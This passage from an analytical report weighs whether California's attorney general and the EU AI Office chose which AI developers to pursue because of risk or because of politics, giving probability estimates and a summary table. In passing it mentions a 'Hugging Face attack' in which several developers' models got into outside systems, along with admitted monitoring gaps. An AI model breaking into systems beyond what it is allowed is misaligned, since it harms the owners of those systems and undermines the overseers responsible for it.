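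Officials with different political interests had already targeted OpenAI. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the attack, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition included Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Bird and those four states' attorneys general are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat, and none of their states depends on OpenAI the way California does. Their agreement makes it less likely that Bonta chose OpenAI out of personal ambition. But they were all reacting to the same heavily reported attack, so the 15 states should not count as 15 independent judgements. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers the whole industry, which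 shows that a regulator could question several developers at once.

Bonta has some innocent reasons for starting with one company. His legal team is small, and OpenAI's admissions probably make it the easiest developer to sue. His office was also looking at Anthropic in September, as Cheng reported. By early December, less than three weeks after the suit, he'd had little time to bring a second case.

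OpenAI's conduct was probably enough to explain why Bonta sued it. About 75% confidence is reasonable given the scale of the attack, the admitted gaps in monitoring and the interest from Republican attorneys general, but too little is known about the other developers' incidents to go much higher. It is impossible to tell whether Bonta spared those developers for political reasons.

The most useful document would contain answers from Anthropic, Google and Meta to the questions Bonta asked OpenAI. If they reported fewer and milder incidents, the case that he singled out OpenAI because of risk would be much stronger. If they reported similar incidents and he still took no action against them after a year or two, selective treatment would be a better explanation. If his office never asked them, it would have had no sound basis for deciding that OpenAI was the worst.

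### The Commission's questions without a fine

If risk drives enforcement of the EU AI Act, the Commission should start by asking questions where it lacks information, and concentrate on the developers with the most dangerous models or incidents. It should impose fines only after it has established a breach and heard the developer's reply. If politics drives enforcement, the Commission could avoid formal cases against American companies for fear of American tariffs, or question foreign developers more harshly to help European ones.

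The lack of a fine within four months doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the first major fine under each of the EU's three earlier digital laws took longer.

The lack of formal proceedings is slightly more informative, because the Commission had opened a case by the same stage of enforcing both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Suppose a determined Commission had a 30% chance of opening an AI Act case within four months, and a reluctant one had a 5% chance. The chance of seeing no case would then be 70% if the Commission were determined and 95% if it were reluctant, or about 1.4 times as high. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of reluctance to 58%.

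The August requests are evidence against reluctance. Mondaq's briefing treats the early use of these powers as a sign that the AI Office is willing to scrutinise developers. That is reasonable, but sending questions takes little effort, and even a reluctant regulator might do it to look busy. If a determined Commission had a 90% chance of sending requests in the first month and a reluctant one had a 50% chance, the probability of reluctance would fall from 58% to 43%. All four inputs are guesses, but more extreme ones would be hard to defend after only four months. Reluctance also isn't necessarily political, since a short-staffed office may put off cases it intends to bring.

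It is harder to judge whether the Commission treated European and foreign developers alike. Its August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so it did not spare every European developer. But the only recipients named are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. An observer would need to know both the full list of recipients and which companies deserved a request. For example, sending requests to 20 foreign developers and 5 European ones would be equal treatment if those were the only developers that had failed to publish a training summary, but it would look like favouritism if 15 European developers had failed to publish one.

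The AI Office might also favour European developers without meaning to. A developer in Paris may find it easier to meet regularly with officials in Brussels than one in China, so the office's neutral-sounding practice of sparing companies formal requests if they are already in close dialogue with it could benefit more European ones. To detect this, an observer would have to check whether the office got the same information from those conversations as it demanded in its formal requests.

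The AI Office sent its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not known to have sent similar ones to Google or Meta, whose models had also got into outside systems. All four companies are American, so a preference for European developers can't explain the difference. Meta's omission is more surprising than Google's, because Meta had not signed the Code of Practice and could therefore expect more questions. Perhaps Google's and Meta's incidents didn't affect Europe, or the office questioned those companies privately.

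No European developer is known to have had an incident like the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can yet compare how the Commission treats European and American companies for the same conduct. A partial comparison is possible for copyright, because anyone can check which developers have published training summaries. If several European developers still had no summary in mid-2027, and the Commission had opened cases only against non-European companies that also lacked one, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

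It is about 95% certain that the lack of a fine so far is not evidence for or against political motives. It is not possible to tell whether the Commission treats developers equally. The AI Office's internal list of the developers it considered for the August and November requests, with its reason for including or leaving out each one, would help most in answering that question. A reason for leaving out Google and Meta, written down before the office sent the November questions, would be strong evidence for an innocent explanation.

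### No known SB 53 action before the summer

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, the law's second month. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. No public penalty action followed in the five months before the Hugging Face attack.

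A risk-driven regulator might have asked OpenAI for documents and then spent most of its time on cases where people had already suffered harm. A regulator protecting OpenAI would have ignored even a clear breach, perhaps while using the same law against less powerful companies. California is not known to have used SB 53's penalties against anyone during those months, so there is no known penalized company to compare with OpenAI.

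Weak evidence is a plausible reason for the lack of action. A judge would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, under a law that no court had interpreted. SB 53 took effect in January, but Forlini reports that OpenAI published the required framework in May, so the state may first have had to establish which policy bound the company in February. The Midas Project's September allegation about missing risk tiers is easier to check, so a continued failure to act on it would be better evidence of unwillingness to enforce the law.

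The low maximum penalty gave Bonta another reason to put the case aside. If four lawyers had worked on it for a year at $250,000 each, the state would have spent $1 million, the most it could win for one violation. A victory would still have set a useful precedent by showing every large developer that courts would hold it to its framework. But his office had more urgent work, such as its investigation of Grok's sexual images, some of which may have shown children.

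The office was also still building its expertise. In February, the office planned to strengthen its technical knowledge through a programme for AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Bonta's staff had told OpenAI that the state was still following how the company kept its products safe. That message makes it less likely that they weren't paying attention, but it doesn't show that they examined the February allegation.

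They may have done so in private. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, but he said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. An inquiry into a less serious allegation could easily have stayed secret for longer, especially if it found no breach.

California could enforce its privacy law from July 2020, but the attorney general didn't announce the first public settlement with a penalty until August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. During those 25 months, his office sent companies private notices, and many fixed their violations. That delay suggests that five months of public silence isn't unusual, although the comparison isn't exact, because the privacy law then gave companies 30 days to correct a problem before the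 state could penalise them.

It is still possible that Bonta lacked the will to act. He had approved OpenAI's restructuring only months earlier, and a finding that the company had already broken a safety law could have embarrassed him. The state's budget also benefited from AI investment. His November suit shows that he was willing to confront OpenAI by then, but the summer's attack had changed both the danger and the politics, so the suit is poor evidence of what he would have done in the spring.

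The reason Bonta's office has not acted cannot be determined, because the breach is disputed, the office is still building its AI expertise and only five months have passed. The most useful evidence would be the office's file on the February allegation, if it kept one. A March letter in which the office asked OpenAI about the missing safeguards would make indifference a very unlikely explanation. A staff recommendation to sue that a senior official rejected without a legal reason would make political protection a much more likely one.

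### Results

The percentages are rough judgements from the public evidence available in early December 2026.

| Question | Judgement | Confidence | Evidence that would most change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was OpenAI's conduct enough to explain California's suit? | Probably yes | About 75% | Answers from Anthropic, Google and Meta to the questions OpenAI received |
| Did California spare the other developers for political reasons? | Cannot be told | None either way | The same answers, and what Bonta does after receiving them |
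| Did Bonta file the suit to win votes in November 2026? | No, because he filed it after the election | Near certain | None likely |
| Does the lack of an AI Act fine suggest political protection? | No, because it is too early for a fine | About 95% | The AI Office's list of developers it considered questioning, with its reasons |
| Did the Commission treat European and foreign developers alike? | Cannot be told | None either way | The same list |
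| Did a lack of will explain the lack of SB 53 action before the summer? | Cannot be told | None either way | The file on the February allegation in Bonta's office |
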